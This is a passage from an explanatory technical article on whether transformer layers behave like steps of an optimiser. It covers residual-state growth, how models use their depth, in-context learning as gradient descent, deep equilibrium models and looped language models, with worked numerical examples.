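But the ratio also falls because the state gets longer as the layers add their outputs to it. In most current language models, each layer works on a normalised copy of the state, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the state. Later layers could compensate by using larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. Csordás and colleagues observed that the state grew rapidly, as expected, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly.

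The state's direction can change less with each layer even when the state isn't settling. Suppose each of 80 layers adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the previous ones. After n layers the state has length √n, so layer 41 turns it by about 9 degrees and layer 80 by only about 6 degrees. But the updates haven't shrunk, and the state after layer 80 points 45 degrees away from the state after layer 40. As with the very small step size in the first worked example, the state moves slowly without being close to a resting point.

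Blayney and colleagues saw an extreme case in randomly initialised models that apply the same layers repeatedly. In one design, the direction of the state seemed to converge only because the state kept growing until each layer's contribution was negligible beside it. They call this an illusion of convergence. Studies therefore need to report the lengths of successive states as well as the angle between them.

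The direction of the updates in Llama also changes around the middle of the network. For most of the first half, the updates point partly against the current state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. After that, they point partly along it, which strengthens what is already there. Updates that pointed exactly along the state would only lengthen it, and the final normalisation would remove that growth. The second half of the network does change the prediction, so its updates must also have components in other directions. Csordás and colleagues warn that this measure can miss new features that a layer writes while also strengthening or erasing old ones.

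The last few layers are harder to reconcile with settling, because by three measures the network is still making large changes there. In Llama, the relative size of the updates rises again at the very end. Lad and colleagues found that the absolute length of the MLP outputs peaks in the final layers of all 11 models they measured. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the ordinary tokens' states also grow sharply in these layers, until the first token's state is less than ten times as large as theirs.

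The pace of improvement also suggests that the predictions don't settle. Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped function makes most of its progress in the first few steps and then slows down. Logit-lens predictions show nearly the reverse pattern. In Llama 3.1 70B they start to approach the final prediction only around the middle layers, and Lad and colleagues found that in Pythia the approach sometimes speeds up near the end. The logit lens may cause some of the early flatness, since the tuned lens decodes better predictions from the same layers. An optimiser that starts near a saddle point can also be slow at first, but it would still have to slow down again before settling.

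### Does extra depth add new computation?

If layers act like steps of an optimiser, a deeper model might take more and smaller steps along the same route. It might instead use the extra layers for calculations that a shallow model has too few layers to perform. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of this second possibility in two ways.

They first tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. They graded maths problems by difficulty and factual questions by the number of reasoning steps, took 20 examples at each level, and calculated the average depth of the influential layers. It didn't increase with either difficulty or the number of steps. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average. On a basic arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation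 did not use later layers.

Csordás and colleagues then compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through each model, matched best. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good match. They conclude that the larger model more likely stretches the same computation over more layers.

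The extra layers may still do some new computation. A linear map can capture most of a state but miss the small part that makes the larger model better, and this evidence comes from a single pair of models. Csordás and colleagues also report that among 132 open models, depth predicts performance even after controlling for other aspects of size. The extra layers must therefore do something useful, even if they only do the same computation more accurately.

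The weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found between neighbouring updates fit better with averaging many separate contributions than with taking finer steps along one smooth path, as "stretched" might suggest. Averaging would also explain why the late layers of Llama hardly depend on each other.

The failure to use more depth for harder problems may come from training and not from the transformer itself. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer and not the question too. Training this way also raised accuracy on problems with longer chains of multiplication and division than in training, from 41% to 48% for standard transformers and from 36% to 63% for a design that shares weights across layers. Fine-tuning a pretrained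 Llama model mostly failed to make later steps use deeper layers, so the way a model uses its layers after pretraining may be hard to change.

### What can a stack with changing weights settle on?

A fixed point is a state that a particular update leaves unchanged. An ordinary language model with 80 layers applies 80 different updates, once each, so a state that layer 40 would leave unchanged can still change at layer 41. To settle, the state would have to be a fixed point of every remaining layer, and ordinary training doesn't require such a state to exist.

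The state can keep moving even if every layer takes an exact gradient step. Suppose layer n moves a number z halfway towards n, which is a gradient step of size 0.5 on the energy ½(z − n)². Starting from 0, z goes to 0.5, 1.25 and 2.125. The moves grow from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approach 1. Each layer lowers its own energy, but the minimum shifts before z reaches it, so the final value depends on the number of layers.

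Repeating the last layer until the state stopped changing would create a different model from the one that was trained, and the state it settled into would not necessarily decode to a better prediction. Repeating the whole stack raises a similar problem, because the first layer of an ordinary model was trained to process token embeddings, not the output of the last layer. Looped language models avoid this by repeating layers during training too, and some of them reach fixed points.

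In an ordinary stack, the decoded prediction can settle while the hidden state keeps changing, because most of that state could change without affecting which token ranks first. Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of an input as the number of layers after which the top prediction no longer changes. In Pythia 12B, they compared this depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer to the same input. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, so answers that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that models settle on function words such as "the" in earlier layers than content words, and that recalling facts and reasoning take more layers.

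This need not contradict the finding that harder problems don't use more depth. Prediction depth is the layer at which the top prediction last changed, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence later computation. Every layer runs on every token, so an easy token can reach its final top prediction halfway through while the remaining layers keep adjusting the probabilities.

Prediction depth is also limited as evidence of settling because it compares each layer's prediction with the model's own final one. The two always agree at the last layer, even if the prediction changed one layer earlier. An early prediction depth does show that the top choice stayed the same through many further updates. But when the top choice emerges only in the last few layers, as with the second "plasma", too few updates remain to tell whether the prediction had settled.

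## Do transformers run gradient descent on the examples in their prompt?

A language model could optimise something during a forward pass without its own hidden state converging. In in-context learning, a model often does better on a new case when the prompt contains a few solved examples of the task, although its weights stay fixed. One explanation is that the layers fit a small predictor to the examples, with each layer taking one learning step to reduce the predictor's error on them. This predictor would improve with depth and exist only implicitly in the hidden states.

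A network can compute this objective during inference because the examples' labels are part of the prompt. In the residual-network experiments, the loss depended on a label the network never receives.

### One layer as one learning step

The simplest version comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The task is linear regression: find a matrix W such that Wx is close to y for every example (x, y). The loss on N examples is

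L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and one gradient step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input q after this step is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes almost the same thing. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, and adds up the results. The two calculations are identical if the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the query is q, and the output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N.

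Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new input of 3, with η/N = 0.1. The examples fit y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. One step of gradient descent moves the weight w from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1 and predicts 3. Attention computes the dot products 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, uses them to weight the labels, and also gets 0.1 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 3.

The second step has to start from w = 1, but the network hasn't stored w, so it changes the labels instead. With w = 1, the predictions for the examples are 1 and 2, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. Fitting these errors from zero gives the same updates to w as continuing from w = 1. Each layer therefore subtracts the new predictions from the slots that hold the labels. The new input also has a label slot, which starts at 0 and accumulates the negative of its prediction.

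| Layers | Implied w | Slot of (1, 2) | Slot of (2, 4) | Slot of the new input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The output operation flips the sign of the last slot. The new input's token must not supply a key or a value, or later layers would process its slot as another example.

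The hidden state also changes less and less here, but as a whole it doesn't take gradient steps. The example slots do take gradient steps, on ½(Σᵢ xᵢrᵢ)², where rᵢ is the number in slot i. The new input's slot depends on the example slots but not vice versa, so the full update fails the symmetry test. The gradient descent is on w, which we can only infer from the predictions.

The construction puts each input and its label in one token, while ordinary text would put them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step rather than two. The first layer seemed to copy each label into its input's token, and the second to perform the gradient step. They couldn't train this copying layer without the softmax. They also show that the same mechanism can fit nonlinear functions if an MLP transforms the inputs before the attention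 layer.

### What small trained models do

This construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Training might find different ones, and a trained model could give the same answers as gradient descent but compute them another way. In the example above, a long run of gradient descent gives 6, but so does dividing any label by its input and multiplying the result by 3. To identify the mechanism, researchers need evidence about the model's internals as well as its outputs.

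Von Oswald and colleagues have such evidence for a single linear attention layer. They trained the layer on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared it with one gradient step of the best fixed size. The two had the same loss, and their predictions changed almost identically when the new input changed. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the output, the trained weights matched the construction, and averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

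The blogger Blaine, in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that this result is close to inevitable because everything in the model is linear. That's slightly too strong, since the layer is linear in the new input but multiplies the examples' inputs and labels together. Still, such a layer can compute only a narrow class of functions. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma later proved that one gradient step is optimal within that class, so the experiment shows that training finds the best function available to the layer.

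Deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To describe them, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step:

new x = (I − γXXᵀ)x

where the columns of X are the inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and γ is 0.1, the new eigenvalues are 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so one step size suits both directions better. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023): under several assumptions about the data, preconditioned steps are optimal for linear attention.

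GD++ matched a trained five-layer model almost perfectly when each layer had its own step size and γ. Overfitting seems unlikely, because this adds only ten free parameters and the match also held on data unlike the training data, though Blaine is suspicious of the parameters. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss, so the evidence for deeper models is mostly about outputs. The match was worse with softmax attention and layer normalisation. In a comment on a blog summary of the work, *Transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, the paper's first author limits the claim of a mechanistic understanding to attention-only transformers on the simple problems studied.

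In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained more standard transformers on similar problems. Later papers reuse their test, in which each prompt contains random 20-dimensional inputs with labels from a new random linear function. The best possible method is least squares, which directly calculates the weights that give the smallest error.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) constructed transformer weights that implement gradient descent and others that implement ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. They then trained a 16-layer transformer and compared its predictions with those of several textbook algorithms. On data without noise, its predictions were clearly closest to those of least squares. One step of gradient descent matched them less well,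 as did a single pass through the examples, taking one step on each. But these are weak comparisons for a 16-layer model, and a longer run of gradient descent would also approach least squares. The best-matching algorithm changed with the model's depth and the amount of noise in the data.

Akyürek and colleagues also decoded the fitted weight vector from the later layers with a nonlinear readout. They call this evidence preliminary. As with the tuned lens, decoding a quantity from a state doesn't show that the model uses it.

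### Faster than gradient descent

Many algorithms end at the least-squares answer, so their intermediate steps distinguish them better than the final answer does. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a separate readout for every layer of a GPT-2-style model and compared each layer's predictions with the successive steps of known algorithms.

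The closest match was iterative Newton's method. Least squares multiplies Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ by the inverse of S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and Newton's method improves an estimate M of that inverse:

new M = 2M − MSM

In the worked example, S is 5 and Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ is 10. If M starts at 0.1, the first prediction is the same as for gradient descent, but the later ones improve much faster:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
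|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains. Newton's fourth estimate therefore equals gradient descent's eighth, its fifth equals the sixteenth, and so on.

In Fu and colleagues' model, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match each additional layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Gradient descent also slows down when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, but this hardly affected the transformer. The model therefore can't be running one plain gradient step per layer.

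Fu and colleagues don't rule out GD++, a variant of gradient descent. They mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that GD++ can imitate iterative Newton and converge as fast. Whether GD++ counts as gradient descent is partly a matter of terminology.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers with linear attention and ReLU layers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no labels. The proof again shows only that suitable weights exist.

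The evidence from small models is therefore uneven:

| Model | Weights that could do it | Outputs that match | Evidence about internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer (von Oswald and colleagues) | One gradient step | One gradient step | Trained weights match after rescaling |
| Several linear layers (von Oswald and colleagues) | Repeated gradient steps | GD++ | Averaging weights raises the loss |
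| 16-layer transformer (Akyürek and colleagues) | Gradient descent, ridge regression | Least squares | Readouts recover the fitted weights |
| GPT-2-style model (Fu and colleagues) | Newton's method | Newton's method | Predictions read from each layer |

### Does a language model fine-tune itself?

All these models were trained only on regression problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) made a much bolder claim about language models trained on ordinary text. They describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that the examples in a prompt affect the model much as further training on them would.

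Their theoretical argument also starts by removing the softmax. The attention output for a query q can then be split into a part from the question and a part from the examples:

output = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

where vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of the i-th example token, and W₀ collects the contribution of the question's own tokens. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to its weights, so Dai and colleagues treat the values as "meta-gradients".

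But every linear attention layer has this form, even one with random weights. Any product vkᵀ is a gradient step on the loss −v·Wk, so the rewriting doesn't show that the layer reduces the error on the examples.

Dai and colleagues' experiments could have shown more. They compared prompting GPT models with up to 32 examples to fine-tuning the models on the same examples, using models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets. The fine-tuning made one pass through the examples, in the same order as the prompt, and changed only the key and value matrices.

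In-context learning also got right 86% of the cases that fine-tuning corrected with the smaller model, and 89% with the larger. Some of this overlap is due to in-context learning's high overall accuracy. On the film-review dataset SST2, the smaller model's overlap was 91.8%, but in-context learning was right on 92.7% of all cases. Fine-tuning's accuracy there was only 73.9%, barely above the 70.5% without any examples. On two other datasets the overlap was well above the overall accuracy, though one of them has just 56 test cases.

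Dai and colleagues also measured how similarly the two methods changed the attention layers' outputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. Blaine points out that random changes usually make a model worse, so any two methods that improve it might look similar by comparison.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before calculating the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two unrelated random changes r and r′ each have length √3, with all three at right angles to one another. The new outputs, z + r and z + r′, both have length 2, so after scaling, the changes are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both contain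 −z/2, which gives them a cosine of 0.25, more than the average in either GPT model. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, their average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then repeated the comparison on untrained models, which can't learn in context. These are the averages over the five datasets they report:

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
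|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, except embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fully untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The untrained models score at least as high as the trained model on similarity of attention outputs, so this similarity can't be evidence of a learned optimiser. The comparison of attention weights supports the original claim better, but the trained model scores higher than both untrained ones on only three of the five datasets.

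Dai and colleagues offer further evidence based on momentum, which optimisers often use to carry part of earlier steps into the next. They added an analogous term to attention and trained two models with 350 million parameters. Average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the new term gives extra weight to recent tokens, which they acknowledge is already known to help language models, so the improvement could occur even if attention isn't gradient descent.

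Deutch and colleagues also identify a more basic mismatch. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on gradients from all the later layers, but in a forward pass an early layer can't depend on later ones. To avoid this problem, they designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own next-token prediction, as in the logit lens, and is updated using only its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. The scores are still low, and they could not rule out unrelated causes for the increase, such as their method's larger updates.

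None of this refutes the account of small models, in which gradient descent adjusts a simple predictor inside the hidden states. In Dai and colleagues' account, it adjusts the language model's own weights. Deutch and colleagues stress that papers use the same words for these two different claims.

### Order, accuracy and missing sub-models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute that either claim explains real language models. They tested LLaMA-7B on the same kind of classification tasks.

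One of their arguments is that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would leave over 99.99% of the entries of LLaMA's key and query matrices at zero, while the real matrices are far denser. That figure overstates the mismatch, because the layer uses these two matrices only through their product. Multiplying both by a suitable dense matrix fills in about half of the entries without changing that product. The other half, which would act on the labels, stays at zero, so some of the mismatch remains. A better objection is that the construction fixes η/N in the weights, while N, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt.

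Shen and colleagues' argument about order is stronger. A gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result whatever their order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can process the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did. Shen and colleagues had already tested order-sensitive optimisers, however. Over ten orderings of eight examples from a news dataset, LLaMA's in-context predictions varied more than those of models fine-tuned with two such optimisers.

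An internal optimiser could still be sensitive to order, because a token in a language model can't attend to later tokens. If we apply this restriction to the two-layer construction and change the second example to (2, 5), the answer for an input of 3 is 5.70 in one order and 5.64 in the other. Without the restriction, it is 5.40 in both. Order sensitivity therefore rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not a similar procedure in which tokens don't use later ones.

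Finally, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on up to eight examples and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those from in-context learning. They updated either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the implicit predictor might be. In every version, the overlap was smaller than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. In-context learning was also more accurate in most settings. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512.

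Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes, which they say tends to overfit so few examples. An internal optimiser limited to a few steps might behave differently. They also acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning, but don't settle whether some part of LLaMA fits a small predictor to the examples.

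The examples in a prompt may often give the model nothing to fit. Blaine gives a prompt that names the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's. The answer can't come from the examples, so it must already be in the weights, and the examples only show what is being asked. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest that a model may recognise the task and rely on what it has already learned. The regression experiments differ because each prompt uses a new random function, which the model has to learn from the examples.

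### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoid the step of removing the softmax. They look at an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for a question on its own, and let the examples change it to a + δ. Then

W(a + δ) = (W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²)a

because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The examples have exactly the same effect on this layer as a specific change to W would have without them.

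This identity holds for any kind of attention, trained or not, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned to optimise. The change to W also depends on the question, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all questions. Suppose W = 2. If the examples raise a from 3 to 4 for one question, the output is 8, as if W had become 2.67. If they raise a from 5 to 6 for another, the output is 12, as if W had become 2.4. Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of adding context tokens one at a time as a series of gradient steps, but each step has its own linear loss, and any update can be written as a gradient step on some linear loss.

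### Steps written out as text

A model can also iterate by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, a method called chain of thought. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, study a single linear attention layer that writes out successive estimates of the regression weights. They first train it to imitate gradient descent. Then they let it generate its own estimates and train it to bring them all close to the true weights.

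After the second stage, the model approximates a faster algorithm that it never saw, the heavy-ball method:

new w = w − α × gradient + β × (w − previous w)

The last term is momentum. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the estimates in the worked example are 3, 5.1 and 5.97, compared with 3, 4.5 and 5.25 for gradient descent. The model can use momentum because its earlier estimates remain in the text, where attention can access them.

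Cai and Cao prove this for very large problems, with specially structured starting weights and one part of the weights frozen. They say that comparisons with the training of real language models are only motivation. Each forward pass produces one estimate, and the iteration happens between passes, so the result doesn't show that successive layers act as optimisation steps.

### Layers built to learn

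Some designers make the optimisation explicit. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues proposed a form of linear attention that learns by the delta rule. The layer keeps a matrix W, and for each token with key k and value v it updates

new W = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

This is exactly a gradient step on ½‖Wk − v‖², the error in predicting the value from the key. W is reset for each text, so it is part of the hidden state, while the trained weights that produce the keys and values stay fixed. With the worked example's inputs as keys, its labels as values and η = 0.1, W goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.92, which gives an answer of 2.76.

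*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) generalises this with test-time training layers, where the matrix W can become any small model, such as a two-layer MLP. As the layer reads the text, the small model learns by gradient descent to predict one learned view of each token from another. Ordinary training of the whole network determines those views, and therefore what the small model learns to predict.

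One gradient step per token leaves much of the error. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an attention layer could instead output the solution of a regression problem. MesaNet, which von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues presented in 2025, nearly does this. At each token it solves for the W that best predicts all the values so far, with a small penalty on large weights. In the worked example with a penalty of 0.1, W is 10/5.1, or about 1.96, and the answer is 5.88. In practice the layer uses an iterative solver that stops when the solution is accurate enough. MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent models but needed more computation at inference.

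These layers are designed to take gradient steps on a stated objective, or to solve it. But the steps run from token to token rather than from layer to layer, and each layer solves its own problem. The objective covers only predicting values from keys, so a layer can solve it perfectly while the network still gives a wrong answer.

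## When does a repeated block settle, and on what?

An ordinary network applies each layer once, so its final state usually isn't a fixed point. A network that repeats one block can settle in the strict sense, meaning it reaches a state that another repetition would leave unchanged. Whether it does depends on the block's weights, how the input enters the loop, and sometimes the solver used in place of repetition.

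### Solving for the resting state

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that some networks with shared weights approach a fixed point as they repeat their block. They proposed skipping the repetitions and solving directly for the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

where f is the block and x is the input. Their solver, Broyden's method, looks for a state at which f(z, x) − z is zero. It uses its earlier steps to estimate how this difference responds to changes in z, and jumps to where the difference should vanish.

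The first worked example fits this form, with f(z, x) = 0.5z + x and an input of 1.5. Broyden's method first moves z from 0 to 1.5, as repetition does. This reduces the difference between f(z, x) and z from 1.5 to 0.75, so another move of 1.5 should remove the rest. The second step makes that move and reaches exactly 3.

The solver's steps are therefore not the network's layers, and different solvers give the same output if they reach the same fixed point. The solver also doesn't have to descend an energy. The squared length of f(z, x) − z is zero at the fixed point z*, but this is another objective that can be defined for any block.

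On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a deep equilibrium transformer had a perplexity of 24.2, against 24.3 for a conventional 16-layer transformer of about the same size. It needed 2.7 GB of memory for training instead of 8.5 GB. However, training took 2.8 times as long as for an 18-layer transformer, and inference took 1.8 times as long. Bai and colleagues also found that, after 12 passes through the training data, a deep stack of repeated transformer blocks tended to oscillate around the fixed point, while the solver converged steadily.

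### Learning from the fixed point alone

The memory saving comes from how the model learns. Ordinary training works backwards through every layer, so it has to store every intermediate state. A deep equilibrium model needs only z*. If a small change in the weights θ moves z*, both sides of the fixed-point equation change by the same amount:

dz*/dθ = J dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the state, taken at z*. Solving for dz*/dθ gives

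dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss with respect to z* gives the gradient for training. This method, called implicit differentiation, relies on the implicit function theorem, which requires I − J to be invertible.

In the example, let w be the weight, 0.5. Then J = 0.5 and ∂f/∂w = z* = 3, so dz*/dw = 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. As a check, raising w by 0.01 to 0.51 moves the fixed point from 3 to 1.5/0.49, or about 3.06.

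However, the solver only approximates z*, so *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* notes that an accurate gradient needs a small tolerance and many solver steps. Many later models use an approximation that takes less computation. If the block is contractive, the inverse equals the sum I + J + J² + …, which in the example splits the derivative of 6 into 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …. Keeping only the first term gives 3, half the true value. The approximation is worst for blocks that settle slowly. With w = 0.9 and an input of 0.3, the fixed point and the first term are both still 3, but the true derivative is 30.

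### One fixed point, several or none

The equation z = f(z, x) doesn't always have exactly one solution. The block z + 1 has no fixed point, and z² has two, at 0 and 1. A contractive block always has exactly one. The condition is that for some κ below 1 and any two states z and z′,

‖f(z, x) − f(z′, x)‖ ≤ κ‖z − z′‖

In the first worked example, κ is 0.5. The block can't have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

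The smaller κ is, the faster repetition is guaranteed to approach z*. Cutting the distance to z* by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 repetitions if each one halves it, but 688 if each one removes 1%. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* adds that the number of repetitions needed also depends on how difficult the input is. The distance to z* is at most the fixed-point residual divided by 1 − κ. With a residual of 0.01, the state is within 0.02 of z* if κ is 0.5, but could be as far as 1 away if κ is 0.99.

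Contraction guarantees a single fixed point, but a block can have one without being a contraction. For example, the block 2z − 3 has a single fixed point at 3, yet repeating it moves a state of 3.1 away, to 3.2 and then 3.4. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) point out in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* that a solver can still find such a point. A deep equilibrium model can therefore output a fixed point that is not an attractor, and a network that repeated the block would never reach it.

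The original design doesn't force the block to be contractive, and training tends to make it less stable. The 2021 paper reports that a model can need more than three times as many solver iterations at the end of training as at the start. Small changes to the architecture made this much worse. For example, a language model without layer normalisation at the end of the block diverged after about 25,000 training steps.

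The 2021 remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for large entries in J at the fixed point z*. Stability there depends on the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, repeating the block converges from any state close enough to z*. The spectral radius can't exceed the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so shrinking the entries enough forces it below 1. With the penalty, models generally ran two to three times as fast, and on CIFAR-10 they needed fewer than six evaluations of the block.

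This encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, because the penalty acts only at the states that the solver reaches during training. A model can also be stable while the norm is still far above 1, so the norm alone is often not enough to determine stability. For example, if the state has 4,096 numbers and J halves each of them, its spectral radius is 0.5 but its Frobenius norm is 32.

### Stability by construction

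Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, build the guarantee into the weights. Their block is σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. They require I − W to be strongly monotone, meaning that for some positive m and every vector v,

v·(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖²

This ensures exactly one fixed point for every input. To enforce it during training, they write

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

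and let training choose A and B freely. Every W of this form satisfies the condition, and every W that satisfies it has this form. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that this lets designers set the margin m in advance.

The condition allows blocks that are far from contractive. For example, if W is −3, σ is ReLU and the input contributes a constant 4, the fixed point is 1, but repeating the block from 0 alternates between 4 and 0 forever. Winston and Kolter show that damping solves this. If each update moves only a fifth of the way towards −3z + 4 before applying the ReLU, the state goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. A small enough fraction works for any block that meets the condition. So even when a fixed point is guaranteed, whether the state settles can depend on how the network iterates.

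The margin has to be positive. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023), a set of lecture notes, shows that a flow can circle its fixed point if the operator behind it is monotone but not strongly monotone. A fixed point that the flow circles in this way isn't a minimum.

Strong monotonicity doesn't require an energy either. If B is zero, W is symmetric, and with a ReLU the fixed point is the minimum of

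½z·(I − W)z − (Ux + b)·z

over states without negative entries. The part B − Bᵀ adds rotation, as in the earlier spiral. It generally removes the energy but leaves the guarantee of a unique fixed point intact.

### Four looped language models

Looped language models usually repeat their block a set number of times instead of calling a solver. Many also have separate layers before and after the loop, each run once. Blayney and colleagues examined whether four of these models settle. One of them, the retrofitted Llama, is an ordinary language model that other researchers converted into a looped one.

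| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical loops in training | Input enters every loop? | State settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |

In one experiment, each model ran for 128 loops on each of 256 random questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with the solution included in the input. The distance between the state after each layer and the state after the same layer in the 128th loop quickly became small for Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

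The distance to the state at loop 128 has to reach zero at that loop in any model, so the evidence for settling is how early the distance becomes small. The distance between successive states would have been misleading on its own, because it also fell to a low level in Ouro. Steps can shrink without the state settling. For example, if loop n moves the state by 1/n, always in the same direction, the 128th move is less than 0.008, but the state travels another 0.69 over the next 128 loops and never stops.

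The test's 128 loops were about four times the typical number in training for Huginn and retrofitted Llama, 16 times for Parcae and 32 times for Ouro. Ouro normally stops after four loops, so its drift matters less for normal use. But the drift does mean that Ouro's final state doesn't approximate a resting state that more loops would reach.

### A cycle inside every loop

Even in the models that settle, the state keeps changing from layer to layer. For example, suppose a loop has two layers, where the first turns z into 0.5z + 3 and the second halves the result. A state of 2 becomes 4 and then 2 again, so the full loop leaves it unchanged even though each layer changes it. The state would settle at 6 if only the first layer were repeated and at 0 if only the second were, but the settled loop reaches neither value.

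Blayney and colleagues prove that if a whole loop leaves the state unchanged, the state after each layer is also the same in every loop. In this sense, each layer has its own fixed point, and the state moves through these points in a stable cycle. Attention patterns settle too, because each layer computes them from its incoming state with the same weights every time.

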